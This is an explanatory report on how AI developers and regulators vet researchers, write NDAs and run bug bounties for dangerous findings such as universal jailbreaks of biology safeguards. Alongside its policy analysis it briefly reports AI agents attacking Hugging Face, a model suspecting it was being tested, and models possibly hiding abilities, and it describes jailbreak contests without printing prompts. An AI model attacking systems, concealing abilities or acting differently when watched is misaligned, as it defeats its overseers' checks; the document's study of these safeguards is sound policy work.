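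Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, live where OpenAI offers the service and pass an identity check. They also need an approved physical security key, a small device that they present when signing in. OpenAI says a passkey stored on a phone does not count, because the secret must stay on a device that nobody can copy. Some individuals may have Red as an exception, but they cannot apply for one. OpenAI does not explain why, though the reason may be that a business can supply administrators, logs and someone to sue. As a result, a freelancer with twenty years' experience of finding software flaws cannot apply for Red, while a new employee of an approved company can have it as soon as an administrator turns it on.

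After approval, restrictions loosen only once an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user also has to switch it on before making a request. Even then, some requests will be refused. Customers may use Daybreak only through the account named in their approval, for their own security work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell it or build it into a product. By default, a business that uses GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must connect from internet addresses on an approved list.

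By May 2026 OpenAI had expanded its access programme to thousands of individuals and organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI said it should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

Someone who holds a dangerous finding could copy most of Daybreak's safeguards, such as requiring a security key to open a shared folder and requiring each researcher to name a project. But the holder cannot revoke access in the same way. A customer removed from Daybreak loses the less restricted model, while a researcher removed from a trusted list still knows the jailbreak. The holder therefore has to rely more on vetting researchers before sharing the finding, with only documents and promises to judge them by.

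### Approving an organisation does not vet its staff

A company that wants Daybreak fills in a form, and its contact person then receives an email from Persona, a firm that verifies identities. Persona runs a "Know Your Business" check, a procedure borrowed from banking, to establish whether the company is real and who is behind it. OpenAI also checks eligibility and suitability, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The customer's administrators then turn on access for the approved users and groups. OpenAI requires an identity check for individuals who apply for the weaker Blue tier, but the published steps for companies do not include one for each employee, so OpenAI relies on the employer to know who its staff are.

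OpenAI spells out that reliance in its programme for biologists, which is open only to organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation also promises to give staff ways to report misconduct, regularly review who has access, run background checks where appropriate and name a person responsible for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. If it breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim as a result, it must cover OpenAI's costs.

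This works better for findings than only checking the company, because it gives the employer duties and a financial reason to carry them out. But it still relies on trusting the employer. OpenAI can demand more documents or end access at any time, but the terms do not require it to inspect anyone. A small laboratory could sincerely promise to watch for insider threats without having any staff who know how to do so.

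The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* covers American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as "Tier 1" materials, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. Each worker has to be cleared through a security risk assessment, then pass a suitability assessment before getting access, and is assessed continually afterwards. Laboratories sort staff by whether they currently need no access, access only in working hours, or access day and night. Workers also have to watch for and report problems in themselves and their colleagues, and the guidance tells laboratories to protect privacy and not tolerate retribution.

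The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 show why vetting researchers only before they are given access is not enough. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence institute, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a genuine identity, a long affiliation, a solid publication record and an official reason to work with anthrax.

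Continuing assessment at least gives colleagues a chance to notice that someone has changed, but it is intrusive, and hardly any holder of a jailbreak could impose it on researchers at another institution. Limiting access to people who need it would be much easier to adopt. Most members of a safety team can do their jobs without seeing the working prompts, so fewer people would need vetting.

### When a regulator does the vetting

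In all these schemes, the holder or the applicant's employer decides whom to trust. The European Union gives that decision to regulators under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. A "vetted researcher" can get non-public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator of the country where the company has its EU base decides on each application. For most of the large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers may apply through their own country's regulator, but it only gives an opinion. The decision should take 80 working days, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

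*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the regulator Coimisiún na Meán, sets out seven criteria. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research and be able to keep the data secure and confidential. They must show that they need the data they request and how long they need it. The project must help people understand or reduce risks to society in the EU, and the researchers must commit to publishing the results free of charge.

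OpenAI does not list independence, funding or publication among its requirements. The European scheme does, because it exists to let outsiders scrutinise a company, and a researcher paid by that company would be a poor choice. The scheme also gives the company less power to refuse. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request, but commercial considerations do not automatically justify withholding data, although they may lead to stricter conditions, such as work inside a secure computing environment. A duty to publish everything would not suit a jailbreak, but a duty to publish whatever is safe to release might, and the holder of the findings would then find it harder to use vetting to hide bad news.

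*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an early, unsuccessful application by two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities. They asked for TikTok data, partly to study paid political content after Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of them had taken part in a pilot of the process. They applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025, and in February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected them on five of the seven criteria. They had full-time university jobs but failed to prove their affiliation because their documents were not in English or Irish. The other failures were more substantial, as the regulator wanted more information about their independence, their security, the data they had asked for and what they would publish.

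Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, and they defend strict rules for such sensitive data. They advise treating an application as a legal case that the whole university prepares, with its lawyers and security officers involved from the start. This is sensible for people at a university, but an independent researcher who has found a jailbreak has no legal team and would fail the affiliation test anyway.

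The system has also been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). After the Irish regulator issued guidance in February 2026, the law firm Matheson noted that the regulator had not yet asked any company to hand over data.

Leaving the decision to the company has worked worse. The same law lets researchers ask platforms directly for public data, and in these cases the platform judges the applicants. The European Commission found that X, formerly Twitter, accepted 4.7% of requests (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making access too difficult, though some of the refusals may have been justified. X has since promised to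 rebuild its process so that eligible researchers are not "excluded in error" (Samuel, 2026, *X's Data Access Remedies*), but Samuel doubts that the earlier refusals were honest mistakes. A company that dislikes scrutiny can use vetting to avoid it, and AI developers have the same temptation when outsiders want to see how their safeguards fail.

The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so OpenAI will have to open data to vetted researchers, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, and the Irish regulator will help supervise compliance, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Nobody yet knows whether researchers could use this route to request records of failed safeguards.

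### A worked example with 10,000 applicants

If attackers are rare, most of the people that even an accurate check refuses will be honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply to see restricted findings and 10 of them are malicious. A check that stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones would turn away 9 malicious people and about 500 honest ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

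The check stops nine of the ten malicious applicants and admits one. It also refuses 5% of the 9,990 honest applicants, which is about 500 people. Only nine of about 509 refusals are therefore correct, or 1.8%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Malicious people admitted | Honest people refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 500 | 1.8% |
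| The check stops 99% of malicious applicants | 0.1 on average | 500 | 1.9% |
| The check wrongly refuses only 1% of honest applicants | 1 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 100 of the 10,000 applicants are malicious | 10 | 495 | 15.4% |

Catching more attackers makes the system safer, but a refusal remains weak evidence of bad intent as long as attackers are rare. In the original example, a company that sent its list of refused applicants to other companies as a warning would be wrong about 98% of the people on it.

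Allowing appeals would let in most of the honest applicants who were refused, but it would weaken security somewhat. Suppose everyone who is refused appeals, and a human reviewer judges nine in ten of them correctly. The number of honest people shut out falls from 500 to 50, but the reviewer also lets in about one more malicious applicant, for a total of two.

Admitting one more attacker among thousands of defenders may be tolerable if applicants receive an account that the company can watch and close. The risk is greater if they receive a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because a single malicious recipient can post it for everyone.

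It is better for the holder of a dangerous finding to invite researchers than to screen 10,000 applicants. If it needs three laboratories to replicate a result, it can approach people whose work it already knows, who are much less likely to be impostors than strangers who fill in a form. It then refuses hardly anyone, because most people never get the chance to apply.

### Missing error rates

OpenAI publishes no error rates in its Daybreak help pages, and the operators of the other schemes described here don't seem to have published any either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many attackers the checks stop or how many honest people they turn away. The available evidence consists of individual mistakes.

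In 2026 OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts, apologised and told their owners to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. In a thread on the company's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported that they had held Blue for more than a month, lost it through the fault and then failed the new check. If this report is accurate, either one of the two decisions was wrong or the rules had changed in between. Another user, Alenezi, who described himself as a certified bug-bounty hunter, reported in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that his identity check kept failing. Nobody has confirmed these reports, and people whose applications went smoothly have little reason to post.

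Applicants are often refused for mundane reasons. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, which covers a separate check on organisations, lists expired documents, blurred photographs and mismatched details among the common reasons for failure. An honest researcher who has changed their surname could easily fail because of mismatched details, which a careful impostor would avoid.

Applicants who fail have little recourse. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no second attempts or appeals. By late November some applicants could try again, but support staff still could not overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. The company may keep the reasons secret so that impostors cannot learn from them, but it could publish totals without helping anyone cheat.

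A company could measure wrongful refusals fairly easily by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of refused applications and count the mistakes. Wrongful admissions are harder to measure because impostors who get in don't reveal themselves. The company could pay testers to apply under false pretences, much as governments send people through airport security with fake weapons. Until someone publishes such results, claims that a trusted list is safe rest on how carefully it was compiled.

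### How lists go stale

A researcher's circumstances can change after a holder approves them. They may move from a university to a company, their laboratory may get a new owner, or their project may end without anyone removing them from the list. A holder that uses an old list to share a new jailbreak may send the prompt to someone whose reason for access ended two years earlier.

Existing Daybreak users had until 1 October 2026 to register a physical key. Anyone who drops below the security standard can lose approval, and then has to verify their identity again and may not get back in. These rules cover only account security. OpenAI publishes no schedule for checking whether individuals still do the work they described when they applied. Its biology customers must report changes to their answers, and failing to do so is a breach of contract. That should work for an honest organisation with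 good records, but much less well for one with something to hide.

The European scheme deals with the problem by approving a researcher for only one specific research project, according to the Bulgarian Communications Regulation Commission's *Data access for vetted researchers*. A holder of dangerous findings could similarly approve each person for one finding, with an end date. This would mean more paperwork for everyone, and in an emergency the holder might have to vet people while a jailbreak was already in use. A sensible compromise would be to keep a list of people whose identity and skills the holder has already checked, and to confirm their current job and their reason for needing the material before sending each new finding.

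## What a non-disclosure agreement does and does not do

The holder of a dangerous finding usually asks the people it has decided to trust to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement gives the holder grounds to sue a recipient who discloses the finding, but it doesn't make the recipient more trustworthy. It often also gives the holder a say over what the recipient publishes, which affects honest researchers far more than dishonest ones.

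AI companies rarely publish these contracts, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes excerpts from the agreements that outside organisations sign before testing the company's models. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative. The signer is a "Supplier" in some and a "Receiving Party" in others, so they probably come from more than one contract.

Suppose a researcher signs a contract with all these terms. OpenAI gives her an unreleased model, and in the second week she finds a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards. She wants to write a paper about it.

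### What she has agreed to

Under the excerpts, confidential information includes what OpenAI tells her, the outputs of the unreleased model, everything she produces during the work and the terms of the contract itself. Her prompt, transcripts and success rate are therefore all confidential.

A model counts as non-public only if OpenAI has not released it by the date she proposes to publish. But another excerpt lifts the restriction only for results from the publicly released version, and testers often work on earlier versions. If she tested an earlier version, she would have to repeat the work on the released model.

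She may use confidential information only to do the job for OpenAI, with a partial exception for her own results. She may use those for non-commercial research and publication if she discloses no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing. Since her results are themselves confidential information, this right is of little use without OpenAI's agreement. She could not build the jailbreak into a filter she sells, and she would need permission to tell a rival developer that the same prompt works on its model.

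The NDA does not cover everything she knows. If someone else publishes the jailbreak, she can discuss whatever has become public. She can also use what she already knew, or what a third party had the right to tell her, if she can prove it. If she had used the technique for years, posting a dated hash of her notes before she signed would help prove that. The excerpts also exempt independent discoveries, but only by staff who never had access to the confidential material. A large organisation can meet this condition by keeping a second team away from the project, but a researcher who works alone cannot, because she has already seen the material.

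She may disclose what a law or court order requires, provided that she tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. If a court demands her transcripts, she can hand them over. The exception does not cover calling a health ministry on her own initiative to warn it, because no law requires her to do so.

Confidentiality lasts two years from disclosure, except that trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Details of how a company trains its models easily fit that description. It is much less clear whether a prompt that defeats the company's safeguards does, and a cautious researcher may not want to risk having a court decide. Nothing in the excerpts shortens the two years if OpenAI repairs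 the flaw. Under Project Zero's policy, by contrast, publication normally follows 30 days after a timely repair.

Before any of this, she has to submit the paper and wait for written approval. The excerpts set no deadline for an answer and list no grounds for refusal, so she can't go ahead if no answer comes. OpenAI says that it reviews papers for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has cleared reports by several testing groups. But a company can sincerely believe that an unwelcome conclusion is inaccurate.

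The excerpts do not mention remedies. Under ordinary contract law, a company can sue a researcher for money it lost through a breach, or ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids her to publish. Some contracts add other remedies. OpenAI's biology programme, for example, makes customers cover certain costs after a breach. The company can also stop working with the researcher without taking legal action.

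### Why the threat is weak

Anyone who cares only about money will keep a secret if the expected penalty for leaking it exceeds the gain. The expected penalty is the chance that the secret's owner detects the leak and identifies the leaker, times the chance that the owner then enforces the contract, times the size of the penalty.

Suppose a recipient can sell a universal jailbreak for $50,000. The party that shared it has a 20% chance of tracing the leak and, after tracing it, a 25% chance of suing and winning. The court would award $400,000. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.25 × $400,000, or $20,000, which is less than the sale price, so the recipient still profits on average. At those odds the award would have to exceed $1 million to deter the sale. Hardly any individual could pay that, and a leaker with $100,000 to lose faces an expected penalty of only about $5,000, whatever sum the contract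 names.

Better detection deters leaks more than a larger penalty in the contract. If the holder could trace 80% of leaks, the expected penalty would rise to $80,000 and the sale would no longer be profitable. But a leak is hard to trace when the leaker can reword the prompt, and a holder may not want to sue because the case would draw attention to the jailbreak. The calculation also assumes that the recipient wants money, and a claim for damages will not deter someone who plans to poison a city's water supply.

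Damages cannot retrieve leaked information. A court can order the leaker to stop, but other people will still have copies, and they never signed the agreement. If someone used the information in an attack, contract damages would compensate the holder for its own losses, but the victims would have no claim under the NDA because they were not parties to it. The same limits apply to the non-disclosure terms that scientists accept before they see Microsoft's restricted protein files.

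NDAs deter people much better when they have a professional future to protect. A testing group that breaks one contract will probably not get another, and the developer can impose that penalty without going to court. But these recipients are also the least likely to sell a jailbreak. Fear of losing access may also make them hesitate to publish unflattering findings that the contract allows them to publish.

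Such people are more likely to reveal a secret by accident than on purpose, and penalties do not prevent accidents. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how they might escape control, keeps developers' secrets day to day. METR sorts information into six levels and limits the most sensitive to the researchers directly involved. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns staff against putting sensitive details in the names of calendar events, which appear on the screens outside meeting rooms, and against betting on prediction markets about topics where they may have inside knowledge. Staff should not even confirm that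 METR lacks access to a model, because enough such denials reveal which models it does have.

These habits probably protect secrets better than any damages clause, but they also limit what everyone else can learn. METR asks its staff not to remark casually that no company is close to some capability, since people would take the remark as inside information. The few outsiders who have seen unreleased models must therefore be the most careful about saying how worried they are.

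### What outside evaluators may publish

METR's position has improved considerably since it began testing models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit and did not provide meaningful oversight, partly because all of it was under NDA. Later contracts required METR to submit certain reports to the companies for approval.

For a pilot study in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved the non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to veto, though they received a draft a week ahead as a courtesy.

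The companies still had considerable influence, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes unusually openly. Any participant could withdraw without public notice until it approved its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company did so. Participants could redact their own information, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report shows that an evaluator still needs a company's goodwill even when the contract gives the company no veto.

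A similar pressure affected the investigation of OpenAI's agents after their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the two groups changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators had influenced their decisions.

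In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators working inside the company should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic disputed that description, saying that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, while it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole texts.

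In November, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, accepted terms for sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions make its conclusions harder to judge. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

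That last rule could matter a great deal. Employees often know about a problem before it appears in any document. Apollo may not be able to prove what they say, but it can tell readers that evidence is missing. The 2025 excerpts contained no such promise. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

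The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body, but it too depends largely on developers' cooperation to test models before release. The detailed terms of that cooperation do not seem to be public, so its reports are the best guide to what it can publish. When it tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, it found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) discusses this finding without printing the prompt. It also reports that Apollo found signs in 52% of samples from one experiment that GPT-5.5 suspected its behaviour was being tested. Confidentiality terms evidently allow some unfavourable findings to be published, but it is harder to know which findings they have kept out.

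The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum openness by default. According to a summary by UK AISI, evaluators would withhold only sensitive details, such as datasets on chemical and biological hazards and insights into jailbreaks. Both this rule and a developer's NDA would keep a working jailbreak prompt out of a paper, but the rule gives the evaluator no reason to hide a score that embarrasses the developer.

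Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms themselves. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent testing groups and a standard for their work, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators settle their rights before a review begins, including access comparable to that of senior staff doing similar work. It warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the review. These terms bind a developer only if it agrees to them in a contract. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that developers largely decide who does the testing, who pays for it and what becomes public.

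### What the public did not hear

The worst cases of overreach did not involve dangerous findings. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The next month OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

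In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong complained that mathematicians who had written problems for the FrontierMath benchmark had not known who was funding it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that, until around the launch of o3, Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had kept back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, and OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

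Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But readers who saw the 25% score in December could not judge it properly without knowing that the company had paid for the test and held many of the answers. Some contributors might have refused to take part had they known. Keeping the problems secret was sensible, since a model can score well by memorising published answers, but keeping the funding secret did nothing to prevent that. One clause in OpenAI's later excerpts makes the terms of a contract confidential, which could allow funding to be hidden again.

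A few months earlier, in May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that staff leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and could not acknowledge that the promise existed. If they refused, they risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign. He said the equity had made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

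This threat avoided nearly all the weaknesses of an ordinary NDA. OpenAI did not need to detect a leak or win a lawsuit, because it controlled the equity and could penalise a refusal to sign. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He later wrote that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and had never used its right to cancel equity, according to *OpenAI open to federal safety testing*. That is some comfort to former staff, but the threat could have silenced them even though no one carried it out, and the public cannot know what they would otherwise have said.

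In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages, which are presumably confidential. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees believe that a frank conversation could get them fired.

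### What developers say in reply

Developers argue that they would share less without confidentiality. OpenAI says NDAs let it give evaluators non-public information, and it has given some of them early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' written reasoning. Evaluators need that material to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities. The companies also fear that people who work inside one laboratory could take its methods to a rival, and the measures under discussion include a ban on working at two laboratories at once, according to Reuters.

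The argument is plausible up to a point. If a company expected every detail of an unreleased model to be published, it would probably share as little as possible. METR's decision to offer a silent exit suggests that it took seriously the risk that companies would refuse. However, METR's pilot also gave it more access to non-public information than earlier projects while removing the companies' right to approve the public report. The pilot shows that a developer can share secrets with an evaluator without controlling the evaluator's conclusions, though one voluntary pilot with four willing companies cannot prove that others would agree.

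The case for non-disclosure agreements does not justify every clause in them. A developer has good reason to protect its training methods, and everybody benefits if working jailbreaks stay unpublished. Neither concern requires a funder to stay anonymous or a former employee to keep quiet about public matters for life.

A company's threat to share less is also weaker if the law requires it to give outside evaluators access. Kalkar and colleagues list several recent measures. An Illinois law passed in 2026 will require the largest AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, and a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months. California's SB 813 sets up a system for approving evaluators but does not require any company to use one.

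### Where the law overrides the contract

Some laws let people break an NDA to report wrongdoing. In the United States, a 2016 trade secrets law protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken that rule, partly by requiring staff to get the company's consent before going to federal authorities.

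Those protections depend on a violation of law, and much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also bars developers of the most powerful models from making or enforcing a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger but does not have to show that the company broke any law. Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

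The protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not cover the hypothetical researcher with the biology jailbreak if she worked for an outside testing group. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee who takes a concern to METR or a newspaper cannot rely on it.

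European law protects more people, but only for reports of legal breaches. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Someone who reports a breach through the proper channels, and reasonably believes that the disclosure is necessary, is not liable for breaking an NDA, and no contract can waive that right. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the public is in imminent danger. An evaluator could therefore report that a company had neglected its duty under the AI Act to reduce serious risks from its most powerful models. She would have a weaker claim to protection if the company had met the Act's requirements and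 the jailbreak still worked.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. Employers could not make staff waive these protections. The bill went to committee and does not appear to have come to a vote in either chamber of Congress.

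## Reporting a dangerous finding to a developer

Few outside researchers who find a jailbreak have an evaluator's contract with the model's developer. Researchers without one who want payment for a jailbreak concerning biological weapons usually go through a private bug bounty. OpenAI has run such a programme since July 2025 and has changed its rules several times.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

The basic challenge has stayed the same. Participants look for a single prompt that makes the model answer every question in a fixed set that it should refuse. OpenAI first ran the contest for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online. It ran two more under the rules in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI replaced these contests with a standing programme.

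| Start | Model | What one prompt must do | Main prize | Smaller prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Answer ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 for answering all ten with several prompts; others at OpenAI's discretion |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without setting off moderation | $25,000 | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop only | Answer five questions on biology, without setting off moderation | $25,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
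| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

Applicants to the standing programme need a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience on a short form. In 2025 OpenAI also asked for a 150-word plan. It wanted people with experience in computer security, chemical or biological risk, or AI red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It also invited testers from its own vetted list. The announcements list no further criteria. OpenAI could still admit applicants it had left out of the first GPT-5.5 group without asking them to reapply.

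Once OpenAI accepts her, she signs the NDA and gets access to the bounty platform. In the first three rounds, the NDA covered everything, including the prompts. In July 2026 OpenAI said only that participants would sign an NDA, so outsiders can't be sure its scope is still the same.

She then has to attack the right product. For GPT-5.5 that was Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding tool. A jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT did not qualify. OpenAI said that after 27 July 2026 only GPT-5.6 would be in scope, and that it would tell researchers in the programme about later changes. Outsiders therefore cannot easily find out whether the programme now covers the GPT-6 models.

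In the first three rounds, the public had the model before the testers began. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and bounty testing started on 16 September. OpenAI let testers start sooner on GPT-5.5, on 28 April 2026, days after its launch, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Even so, a bounty that starts after release gives attackers a chance to find a weakness first.

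OpenAI decides whether the biologist's prompt wins. The announcements don't mention an outside judge or a way to appeal. Before July 2026, only the first universal jailbreak earned the main prize, so someone who later submitted a different but equally dangerous one might have received much less. The July 2026 announcement omits the word "first", so several people may now be able to win.

OpenAI does not promise in any of the announcements to fix a flaw by a certain date or to tell the finder once it has. It also doesn't seem to have announced the results of any round. When it doubled the prize, it did not say whether anyone had claimed the smaller one. It may have wanted more people to try because nobody had succeeded, or it may have wanted to find the remaining jailbreaks after several people had. The public cannot tell which is true, and the two possibilities have very different implications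 for the safety of the models.

OpenAI could also publish how many findings its biology programme has rewarded and the typical time to a fix. Attackers would learn almost nothing from these figures about how to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary security flaws rewarded 409 of them between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

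OpenAI has also allowed an outside group to publish much more about a weakness in its biology safeguards. SecureBio, which works on preventing biological disasters, got early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the separate conversation filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The model went on sale on 17 November, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described the episode two weeks later.

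The comparison is somewhat too favorable to OpenAI. SecureBio was describing a weak layer that OpenAI had already repaired. That layer sat behind a strong one, and every version with the full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout. A universal jailbreak in the bounty, by contrast, defeats the whole system. But the episode shows that a company can let outsiders describe a flaw and its repair without releasing the prompts.

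### Anthropic's closed and open tests

Anthropic ran a closed test and an open test of the same kind of defence. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check a model's inputs and outputs and block material that could help with weapons.

In the closed test, which Anthropic ran with the bounty company HackerOne, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so it might not have been practical to release.

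From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anybody attack an improved version, which refused harmless questions only slightly more often than the unprotected model did. The new test had eight questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total may exclude people who failed it.

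Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, another had something close to it, and the other two each used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to pass every level by any means. It also paid the other two successful entrants, for a total of $55,000. That is about $15 for each hour participants spent attacking the system. The rate is very low for skilled testing because most participants earned nothing.

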